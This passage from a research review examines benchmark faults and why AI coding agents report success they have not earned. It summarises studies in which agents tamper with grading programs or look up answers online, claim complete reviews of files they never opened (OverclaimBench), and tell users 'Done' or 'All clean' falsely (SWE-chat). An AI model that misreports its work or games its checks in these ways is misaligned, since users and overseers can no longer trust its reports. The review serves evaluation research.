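| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

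Removing tasks changes a score even if the agent performs as before. Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0, solving 25 of 74 tasks. If it had failed all eight of the tasks that were removed, the removals alone would have raised its score to 25 out of 66, or 38%. Reaching 44.5% took about four more solved tasks, which must have come from the repairs, the larger resources or luck. The leaderboard gives a margin of 3.8 points for the 44.5% score. For the other four models, removals and luck could account for the whole change.

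Fable 5's failure rate fell from 66% to 56% between the two versions of the benchmark, a drop of about a sixth. The others' failure rates fell by a much smaller share or rose. These changes are rough estimates of the share of failures caused by the benchmark, since version 4.0 may still contain undiscovered faults.

The scores of later models are better evidence that the agents caused the remaining failures. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, solves 23.6% of the tasks in version 4.0. Opus 5, from July, solves 53.9%, and Opus 5.5, from September, 64.8%. All three ran in Claude Code on the same 66 tasks with the same time limit. Any task that Opus 5.5 solves can be solved under those conditions, so at least 41 points of Opus 4.8's 76-point failure rate cannot be blamed on the benchmark. Claude Code may have improved over those months, and the models ran at different effort settings, but neither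 difference would make the tasks unfair.

Agents also fall short on tasks that were not designed as benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

### What a score means when the tasks change

Terminal-Bench is now a continuous benchmark, whose maintainers add, repair and remove tasks as models improve. They remove a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it in all five attempts. Removing such a task lowers agents' scores even if the agents have not changed. The rule is strict and removed only two tasks in version 4.0, so its effect is still small. The new task set in version 3.0 affected scores far more.

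The best scores over time are therefore misleading. They were 52% in June 2025, more than 80% a year later and 34% the month after that, although agents had not become worse. Agents' scores are comparable only if the agents attempted the same tasks, as the three Opus models did.

The version numbers now indicate whether old results are still valid. The first number changes when the tasks or their environments change, so agents must run again. The second changes when only the grading changes, so the maintainers can regrade saved output. Changes to the third number don't affect scores.

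Low scores on a new release also depend on how the maintainers select tasks. If they look for tasks that current agents fail, they will tend to select broken ones. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed tasks are impossible to pass because they are faulty, and agents solve 80% of the other 90. Keeping only the tasks that agents fail leaves 18 sound tasks and 10 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 10% to 36%. Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, made a similar point in August 2026: a task that every agent fails may be unfair, and from the outside it looks the same as a difficult one. Reviewers therefore check that a reference solution passes, and a high failure rate on a new benchmark deserves some suspicion until a later model solves the tasks.

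By late November 2026, the best models solved about two-thirds of the tasks in version 4.0. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. One task is worth 1.5 points and the official leaderboard's margins of error are around three points, so these results don't establish how the three models rank. Version 4.1 uses the same 66 tasks with updated tests, so its scores may differ.

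### Tasks taken from real terminal sessions

A benchmark without faulty tasks may still test the wrong things. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *TerminalWorld* that experts who write tasks tend to produce difficult puzzles instead of the work people actually do. They built their own tasks from text recordings of terminal sessions that developers shared on the site asciinema.

Of the 80,870 original recordings, 9,492 remained after the removal of those with private data, destructive commands, full-screen text editors and other problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each into an instruction describing the desired end state and a clean script of the commands that reached it. Claude Code then tried to rebuild a machine on which the script would run, and succeeded for 5,035 recordings.

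Claude Code also wrote the tests. They had to pass after the full script ran, fail on an untouched machine, and catch at least one problem when part of the script was missing. These requirements left 1,530 tasks. The researchers chose 200 of them, favouring longer and more specialised ones, and checked each by hand.

The tasks are more varied than Terminal-Bench's, and 91% of the commands in their solutions don't appear in that benchmark. It is less certain how well the tasks represent ordinary work, because fewer than 2% of the recordings were kept, and Chu and colleagues note that most of the source recordings are planned demonstrations rather than messy debugging sessions.

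The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62.5% of the 200 tasks with the Terminus 2 scaffold. Its scores were much lower with other scaffolds, but in many of those runs the test software failed before the agent could start. The counts in the third column follow from the published percentages.

| Scaffold for Opus 4.7 | Solved, out of all 200 tasks | Tasks never started | Solved, out of tasks started |
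| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminus 2 | 62.5% | 7 | 64.8% |
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 9 | 60.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.0% | 26 | 59.8% |
| OpenHands | 45.0% | 43 | 57.3% |

OpenHands has 110 failures in this table, and in 43 of them the agent never typed a command. Excluding such cases reduces the gap between the best and worst scaffolds from 17.5 points to 7.5, and almost eliminates a five-point gap between Codex and Terminus 2 with GPT-5.5. This is the clearest case of test software producing failures that look like an agent's, although more than a third of the tasks remain unsolved even with those cases excluded.

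Failed attempts used 3.3 times as many tokens as successful ones and took 1.4 times as long. They made up 43% of attempts and 63% of the cost. Chu and colleagues conclude that agents keep exploring without making progress. That is plausible, but harder tasks would also produce longer runs and more failures. In one run, the agent had to create a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents. It spent 56 turns assembling the file's binary structure by hand and never tried the two DjVu programs already installed.

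In 55.3% of failed runs, the agent never used a specialised tool that appeared in the reference solution. That alone doesn't explain the failures, because successful agents' commands also differed from the human's, with a median overlap of only 21.4%. A comparison would need the percentage of successful runs in which the agent never used such a tool.

More effort does not always help, even on the same tasks. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum effort setting than at the next one down on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether code changes are good enough to merge. The maximum setting also cost more, averaging $44.70 per task.

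*TerminalWorld* claims that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 barely predict scores on its new tasks, with a correlation of 0.20. GPT-5.5 scored nearly 83% on Terminal-Bench but 53.5% on the new tasks, below Kimi K2.6, which had scored 66.7% on Terminal-Bench. But the correlation is very imprecise because it covers only eight models. By the usual approximation, its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong. The models' scores on the new tasks also lie within 14 points of one another, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The Terminal-Bench scores came from official reports, whose scaffolds can add several points, whereas every model attempted the new tasks in Terminus 2. The result shows that a high Terminal-Bench score does not guarantee success on other tasks, but it does not show that the two kinds of task are unrelated.

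### Scientific work

Terminal-Bench-Science applies the same format to research. Scientists proposed 920 tasks from their own work, such as reconstructing images, fitting models and proving theorems, and 70 made it into the first release. Opus 5, the best model at launch, solved 30.0% of them, and Fable 5 solved 21.4%. These initial scores were low partly because reviewers had rejected tasks that frontier systems could already solve easily.

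Scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose quickly. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1% and Opus 5.5 had reached 63.3%, according to the benchmark's rankings page. In November, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra nine points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). That would be about 77% if both models were tested under the same conditions. Most of the tasks that agents failed at launch were therefore solvable, and the failures came mainly from the agents.

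Models that score about the same on general terminal work can also differ on the science tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 are almost level on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 58.2% and 57.9%, but Fable 5.1 solves only 40.0% of the science tasks. Rankings also vary by field. At launch, Opus 5 led Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every area except the mathematical sciences, where Terminal-Bench puts Fable 5 first with 33.3%. The format is the same in every field, so a general weakness in terminal work cannot explain these differences, and knowledge of the subject probably matters too.

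### Passes that agents did not earn

Benchmarks can also err in the agent's favour. If the tests run on the machine where the agent worked, the agent can tamper with a program the tests use, and the tests may then pass even if its work is wrong. Terminal-Bench 3.0 introduced grading in a second container, which prevents this. When reviewing new tasks, the maintainers also run an agent that tries to pass them without doing the work.

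A separate container cannot stop an agent from finding the answer online. Agents on Terminal-Bench 3.0 have internet access because its maintainers want to test them with all their tools. Agents are told not to search for solutions to the specific task, an instruction the maintainers describe as surprisingly effective. Even so, version 4.0 dropped the two tasks whose solutions had become public.

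Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives zero to any attempt that would have passed but broke the rules, and publishes the share of such attempts separately. Without that figure, readers could not tell an agent that cheated from one that failed without cheating.

An unearned pass counts a bad run as a success, as happens with the solved runs in which agents destroyed data. It can also cancel out an unfair failure in the overall score. If 5% of all runs deserved to pass but failed because of a faulty test, and another 5% deserved to fail but passed by cheating, the overall score is correct but one run in ten has the wrong label. Those wrong labels introduce errors when researchers compare successful and failed runs to learn why agents fail, or check an agent's confidence against its results.

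## The view that agents cannot tell their successes from their failures

An agent may claim success on a task it has failed because it cannot judge its own work. It then reports its best estimate of what happened, but the estimate is wrong. To judge its work, an agent needs to know how often it succeeds on average, which tasks are too hard for it, and whether the attempt it just finished worked. It could know some of these without the others. The agent in the earlier example, which gives a 30% chance of success on every task, knows only its average.

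### Predicted and actual success

Kaddour and colleagues ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. These are the average estimates that a separate, read-only instance of the same model gave at each stage:

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | Finished patch | Finished patch, after a bug hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
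| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Reviewers of the finished patches overestimated success by 38 percentage points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. Most of Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, whether or not the patch worked. Claude's estimate three-quarters of the way through is the only average in the table that is too low.

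Faulty tests could explain some of the agents' apparent overconfidence but not all of it. A correct patch that fails a bad test counts as a failure, which makes the agent's success rate look lower than it is. Cuadron and Gupta cite a July 2026 audit in which OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks to be broken. Even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests had rejected a correct patch on every one, the true success rates would be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude, still below the 73%, 77% and 61% that the reviewers predicted.

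### Judging a task before starting it

Discrimination was poor at every stage. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Before the work | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | Finished patch | Finished patch, after a bug hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
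| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished patch, although the reviewers had strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch draws attention to how plausible it looks and away from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on the exact name of a Chromium setting, which it had no way to look up. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, although the name was still just as uncertain. The patch failed.

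Another, simpler explanation is that an estimate made before the work can only reflect the task, and some tasks are visibly harder than others. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) treats difficulty as a confound because a confidence score can separate easy tasks from hard ones without indicating whether the current attempt is going wrong.

A model can correctly predict that a task will be hard and still misjudge its own attempts afterward. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-9B attempt a terminal task called mlflow-register 32 times. The model estimated its chance of success at 18% beforehand, and it succeeded once. When it later read the logs of its 32 attempts, it scored 31 of them as successes.

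The advantage of early estimates may not be real. For GPT, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. Claude's intervals overlap as much, and none of the three differences is statistically significant. All three favor early estimates, but this is weak evidence. Three independent differences would all point the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and these aren't fully independent because the models attempted the same tasks. Only GPT's early estimates were better calibrated than its later ones. Gemini's early estimates averaged 99%, so they had almost no room to rank tasks by their chance of success.

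The before and after estimates may both contain some information. Taking the higher of the two gave the best ranking for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), though it made the overconfidence worse.

### Falling confidence during a run

Between the first checkpoint and the last, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". These drops would not have helped an operator stop failing runs early, because average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within five points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38), so stopping the runs with the largest drops would have stopped somewhat more of the successful ones.

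The lower estimates did improve calibration. GPT's ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19 during the run because its actual success rate was low, so any general drop brought the estimates closer to it. Gemini is a partial exception to the finding that doubt was uninformative. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though with only 22 successes this could be chance.

Claude's average estimate then jumped from 17% near the end of the run to 61% for the finished patch. The estimates probably depended on what the estimating agent saw. A partial log contains unsolved problems and abandoned attempts, while the reviewer of a finished patch sees only the task, the change and the modified code. Fixes made in the last quarter of the run are a less likely explanation, because the agent's actual success rate was only 27%.

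These estimates came from a second agent, so they don't show what the working agent would have said. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent for its own estimates. They ran ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose fixes are much shorter than those in SWE-bench Pro. After every tool call, the agent estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave one more estimate after submitting its answer.

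All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less so. Unlike the Sonnet models, Claude Opus 4.5 became less confident when it was an outside reader. The models and tasks differ, but so does the point of view, since the Sonnet models were judging their own work while doing it.

The two studies agree that seeing more of the work does little to improve discrimination. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better in their estimates after submission than in their estimates after one tool call. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, because their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. Confidence on the failing tasks then caught up, and discrimination fell below its starting level. Several Sonnet models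 recovered much of the lost discrimination when asked to reflect on the submitted answer. Barkan and colleagues were surprised that models with reasoning turned on did no better than the others.

An agent's confidence during a run can also seem to predict success when it only reflects the run's length. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models state their confidence at every step of simulated household tasks. The product of GPT-5.1's confidences predicted success very well, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96 depending on the prompt. But replacing every confidence with a random number gave 0.92 to 0.94, and one divided by the number of steps did at least as well as the model's confidences, at 0.96 to 0.99. Failed runs were longer, and each extra number below one makes a product smaller. The published formula takes a root that would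 remove most of this effect, but the reported error scores fit a plain product.

### Asking for bugs

A reviewer who sets out to confirm that a patch works may overlook what is missing from it. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told some reviewers to look for bugs before estimating the chance that a patch worked. One patch, which failed, was meant to include a new identifier in the search results of Open Library, an online book catalogue. It added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. An ordinary reviewer noted that the program handled other identifiers in the same way and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function left the identifier out of the response, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

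Across all 100 tasks, the bug hunt lowered each model's average estimate by 12 to 15 points. The share of failed patches given an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. Calibration improved for all three models, but the estimates were still 20 to 40 points too high. The review cost $0.52 per patch, up from $0.23.

Lower estimates are evidence of better judgment only if they drop more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT's estimates dropped almost equally for both, as the earlier figures showed, and rescaling its ordinary estimates gave better calibration than the bug hunt did. But rescaling needs past results, which someone starting on a new kind of task doesn't have.

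The other two models may have found real faults in the bug hunt. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad patches and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude (p = 0.09) and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini (p = 0.18), but neither gain is significant, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The Open Library case shows that a bug hunt can work as intended, but not how often it does.

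Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found the same general shift towards doubt in a later study, *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. They gave reviewers structured evidence about patches by GPT-5.4, without checking whether the evidence was true. The reviewers caught more defective patches but also rejected more good ones.

Asking several models for a second opinion does not solve the problem when they share a bias. Before the work began, all three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. After a bug hunt, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

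### Whether models favour their own work

Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference, a model's tendency to favor work that resembles its own, cannot explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, they had GPT and Gemini review their own patches and each other's. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, which they read as self-preference. Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%, which they read as the opposite. Overconfidence appeared in every combination of reviewer and patch author.

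Their conclusion holds, but the numbers may not be evidence of self-preference. Both reviewers rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. GPT solved more of the full set of tasks (35% against 22%), so both reviewers may have roughly recognised which model's patches were better. Within each set of patches, they were poor at telling good from bad, with AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.57.

### Terminal tasks and other kinds of work

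Terminal agents do more than repair software repositories. Suvarna and colleagues tested the confidence of three open models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used the large GLM-5.2 and two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for terminal work. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The researchers compared these estimates with the results of up to 32 attempts per task, which measure the true chance of success much better than a single attempt.

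All three models were overconfident. GLM-5.2 predicted success 15 percentage points too often, Tmax-9B 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

On an easier set of terminal tasks, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and about 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Using each model's average success rate as its estimate for every task would have scored about 0.20 for GLM-5.2 and 0.25 or slightly less for the other two. Taken at face value, none of the models' estimates were more accurate than its average success rate.

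The same study contains some of the best evidence that "cannot tell" is too strong. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the logs of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and submitted the attempt that the model scored highest. Picking at random would pass 21.6% of the time, and a perfect judge would reach 56.2%. Qwen3.5-9B's picks passed 35.8% of the time, and GLM-5.2's picks from the same attempts passed 44.0%. Knowing which tasks are hard could not help, because the models were comparing attempts at the same task. Even Qwen3.5-9B, the most overconfident model, could evidently recognise some of its own failures when it had other attempts to compare them with.

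Barkan and colleagues likewise found that overconfident models could partly predict which tasks they would solve. On 1,140 short Python tasks, every model they tested overestimated how often it would succeed, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by their likelihood of success. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although the Claude models improved with each step up in ability.

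They then tested whether models could use this knowledge to make decisions. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Most models accepted too many at first. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half, and its profits rose, although its ability to rank the tasks had not improved. Declining contracts at random would not have raised its profits, so it must have been declining the ones it was more likely to fail. GPT-4.1 also saw its failures but barely changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and it continued to earn roughly nothing. Both models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, so their losses came from inaccurate estimates.

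Agents doing other kinds of work show the same bias. Matsnev tested GPT-5.1 and four other models on shopping, household and general web tasks, and every model's confidence was too high. GPT-5.1's ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. How well its confidence separated successful runs from failed ones depended on the task. With the simplest prompt, its confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.86 for shopping but 0.42, worse than guessing, on simulated copies of real websites.

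A single confidence number can also mix up different doubts. An agent asked to "find me a shirt" may be unsure whether it can use the shop or unsure which shirt the user wants, and only the second doubt calls for a question. Matsnev had agents give a separate number for how incomplete the request was, and ask the user whenever that number was high. In a test where half the requests lacked details, the average F1 score (which combines how many incomplete requests the agent caught with how often its questions were warranted) rose from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping. Part of the gain may have come from the new prompt, which explained much more fully when to ask. Across all the benchmarks, the share of tasks solved fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes this drop to the extra demands of the prompt, but it is small enough to be chance.

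### Newer models

The models Kaddour and colleagues tested are now several generations old. Success rates have since risen, which reduces overconfidence even if agents judge their own work no better. At the 95% success rate that Cuadron and Gupta found for single coding requests, an agent could be well calibrated by saying 95% every time, so discrimination, the ability to tell successes from failures, is the more important test for newer models.

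Cuadron and Gupta tested this view. To remove differences in difficulty, they paired each of 1,090 wrong implementations with a correct one of the same request by the same model. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, then judged each implementation without knowing which model had written it. Unlike the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study, they could write and run their own tests. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The models therefore differed mainly in how strict they were, and very little in how well they could tell correct implementations from wrong ones. GPT-5.2-Codex differed in the same way with and without the bug hunt.

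This is a harder test than choosing among Qwen3.5-9B's attempts. A pool of 32 logs from a small model probably contains many obvious failures, with visible error messages, and the judge only has to pick one good attempt. In Cuadron and Gupta's set, the agent that wrote each wrong implementation had already failed to notice the mistake. Those are the mistakes that matter for false reports of success, but the result does not mean that agents would miss a program that crashes.

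Reviewers did somewhat better in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 patches to Django, a web framework, at three levels of effort. All the patches had passed the benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones, so they could partly tell wrong patches from correct ones. Most rejections of wrong patches also named the defect that the stricter test had caught.

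The models accepted fewer wrong patches at high effort than at low effort, although the difference was not statistically established for Sonnet. Opus's acceptance rate fell from 67% to 45%, and Haiku's from 78% to 51%. Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning made no difference, perhaps because the effort setting also affects how many commands the reviewer runs. Even at high effort, each model accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, since for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. When Shen, Zhang and Wang excluded those 32 patches, they could no longer show that high effort was better.

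*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested forecasts by research agents that use newer models, though not forecasts of coding success. Six models proposed small experiments and predicted whether each would reach a threshold that the model had set. Their forecasts were more accurate than a base rate. But a fresh instance of the same model, which saw only the starting paper and the proposals, was about as accurate, so the agents' reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage.

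The GPT-6 models' forecasts were too optimistic, while those of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too pessimistic. This may be partly because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter thresholds. Their sound experiments reached those thresholds 25% of the time, compared with 52% for the two Claude models. Separate agents ran the experiments, so a wrong forecast in this study is not quite a failure of self-knowledge.

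In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents looked for statistical models that could forecast investment returns. When agents concluded they had found one, they put its chance of beating a simple benchmark at an average of 59% with Opus, 69% with Sol and 66% with Terra. The actual rates were 41%, 48% and 35%. These figures cover only positive conclusions, so they don't show whether the agents were too optimistic overall. Adding the stated probability to the agent's yes-or-no conclusion barely improved predictions of the result.

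### What would help an agent judge its work

More information about the task does not reliably improve an agent's estimates. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5 agents working on scientific tasks expected higher scores than they got. Letting them reason made virtually no difference to this gap, but telling them more about how to do the task narrowed it. That information also raised their scores, so the gap may have narrowed because the agents did better work rather than because they judged it better. In *AgentTime* (2026), giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 more evidence about a programming task did not consistently improve their forecasts of how long they would take to complete it.

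Evidence about the result itself is much more useful. When Guo and colleagues gave six reviewers the official test results for 122 patches, five caught more bad patches and rejected fewer good ones, and two judged every patch correctly. Those tests were also the standard for which patches counted as correct, so this was close to giving the reviewers the answers. Still, it shows that most of them could use decisive evidence when they had it, and that their earlier mistakes came largely from lacking it.

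An agent has to produce that evidence itself, and telling it to do so may not be enough. Wiedmann and colleagues found that instructions to verify an answer barely changed how much their agents checked, but a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. A model's stated confidence may also leave out some of the information in its internal activations about how the run went, so Mammen and colleagues look for signs of failure there instead.

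## The view that agents report more than their own records support

The second explanation for false reports of success is that the agent's context already contains evidence that its work is incomplete, but the final report omits or contradicts it. An agent can easily be wrong about whether its patch works, since finding out may require tests it never ran, but it has less reason to be wrong about which files it opened, because its context contains every command it issued. Researchers test this explanation by comparing reports with trajectories, without asking the agent how confident it is.

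### Reviews of files that agents never opened

Smyth and colleagues built the most direct test, a set of file reviews called OverclaimBench. It has five scenarios: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100), a release check on a payments service (221), a collection of mathematical proofs (240) and a software team's backlog (519). In each one, the agent had to review the files, write a one-page brief and explain how it had scoped the review. Every collection fits in the context window of every proprietary model, so length did not force those models to skip anything. The largest collection takes up 76% of the smallest window, and the others take up 27% or less.

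Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' scaffolds, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. This understates how often reviews were incomplete, because a file counted as touched if the agent read a single line of it. The agent read every line that the program could check in only 19.3% of runs. In 52.8% of the 774 runs with unread files, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% its report didn't mention the unread files. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and 80.4% of these 774 runs ended in one or the other.

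| Model | Runs with unread files | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
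| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

(The last three columns are shares of the runs with unread files.)

The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Claude Opus 5's reports always addressed coverage, either admitting the gap or denying it. Grok-4.6's reports rarely contained a false claim but usually left the gap out. In incomplete runs, the three Claude models made explicit false claims more often than the three GPT models (65% against 48%), but the GPT models produced more misleading reports overall (94% against 73%). A ranking of the models by honesty would therefore depend on whether omissions count as dishonest.

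In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full. In a release check, GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and GPT-5.6 Terra never mentioned that it hadn't read 85 of the files. Claude Opus 5 gave a short, honest account of another proof review. It said it had read 74 proofs line by line, gave the number from each folder, and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap.

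Smyth and colleagues had also planted between one and four defects in each scenario. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The unread files explain most of this difference. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, but only 1.8% of the rest. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. Still, an admitted gap lets the user know to check further, unlike a false claim of completeness.

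These rates don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

Agents did better on small jobs in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026). Each agent got a small repository, a one-line instruction and a chance to take a shortcut that would look finished. In most of the 14 set-ups, the agent never passed off the shortcut as a finished job in 12 runs, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. With only 12 runs, a set-up that never did this could still have a true rate of about 22%. But the contrast suggests that overclaiming is more common when the honest work is long and tedious.

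### Reviews divided among subagents

Some scaffolds let an agent delegate work to subagents, which are additional copies of a model, each with its own context. If agents skip files because reading them all is tedious, delegation should help. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the rest.

Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty.

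By these figures, the share of all reviews that were misleading still fell from about 46% without subagents to about 30% with them, because many more reviews were complete. The higher rate of misleading reports among incomplete reviews may also reflect smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook.

Delegation also complicates the claim that the evidence was in the agent's own context. The main agent receives only what its subagents send back. If a subagent skips some files but reports reading them, the main agent may repeat the claim because nothing in its context contradicts it. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". But delegation can't explain the main result. When Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 could choose whether to delegate, they falsely claimed a complete review in 74% of the incomplete runs where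 they worked alone and 56% of those where they delegated.

### False claims in real conversations

Yang and colleagues looked for false reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They started with cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They were able to sort 339 such claims into four overlapping categories.

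| Category | Share of claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent filtered a code checker's output down to a line saying that 236 files had been checked, and reported "All clean" |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent named one audio function as the reason that playback was silent, though nothing had isolated that function |
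| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as "deployed and healthy", but the health check had covered an older version |

Yang and colleagues introduce the problem with an example in which a user reported that a program was failing because database tables were missing. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined the routine only after that, and found that it discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

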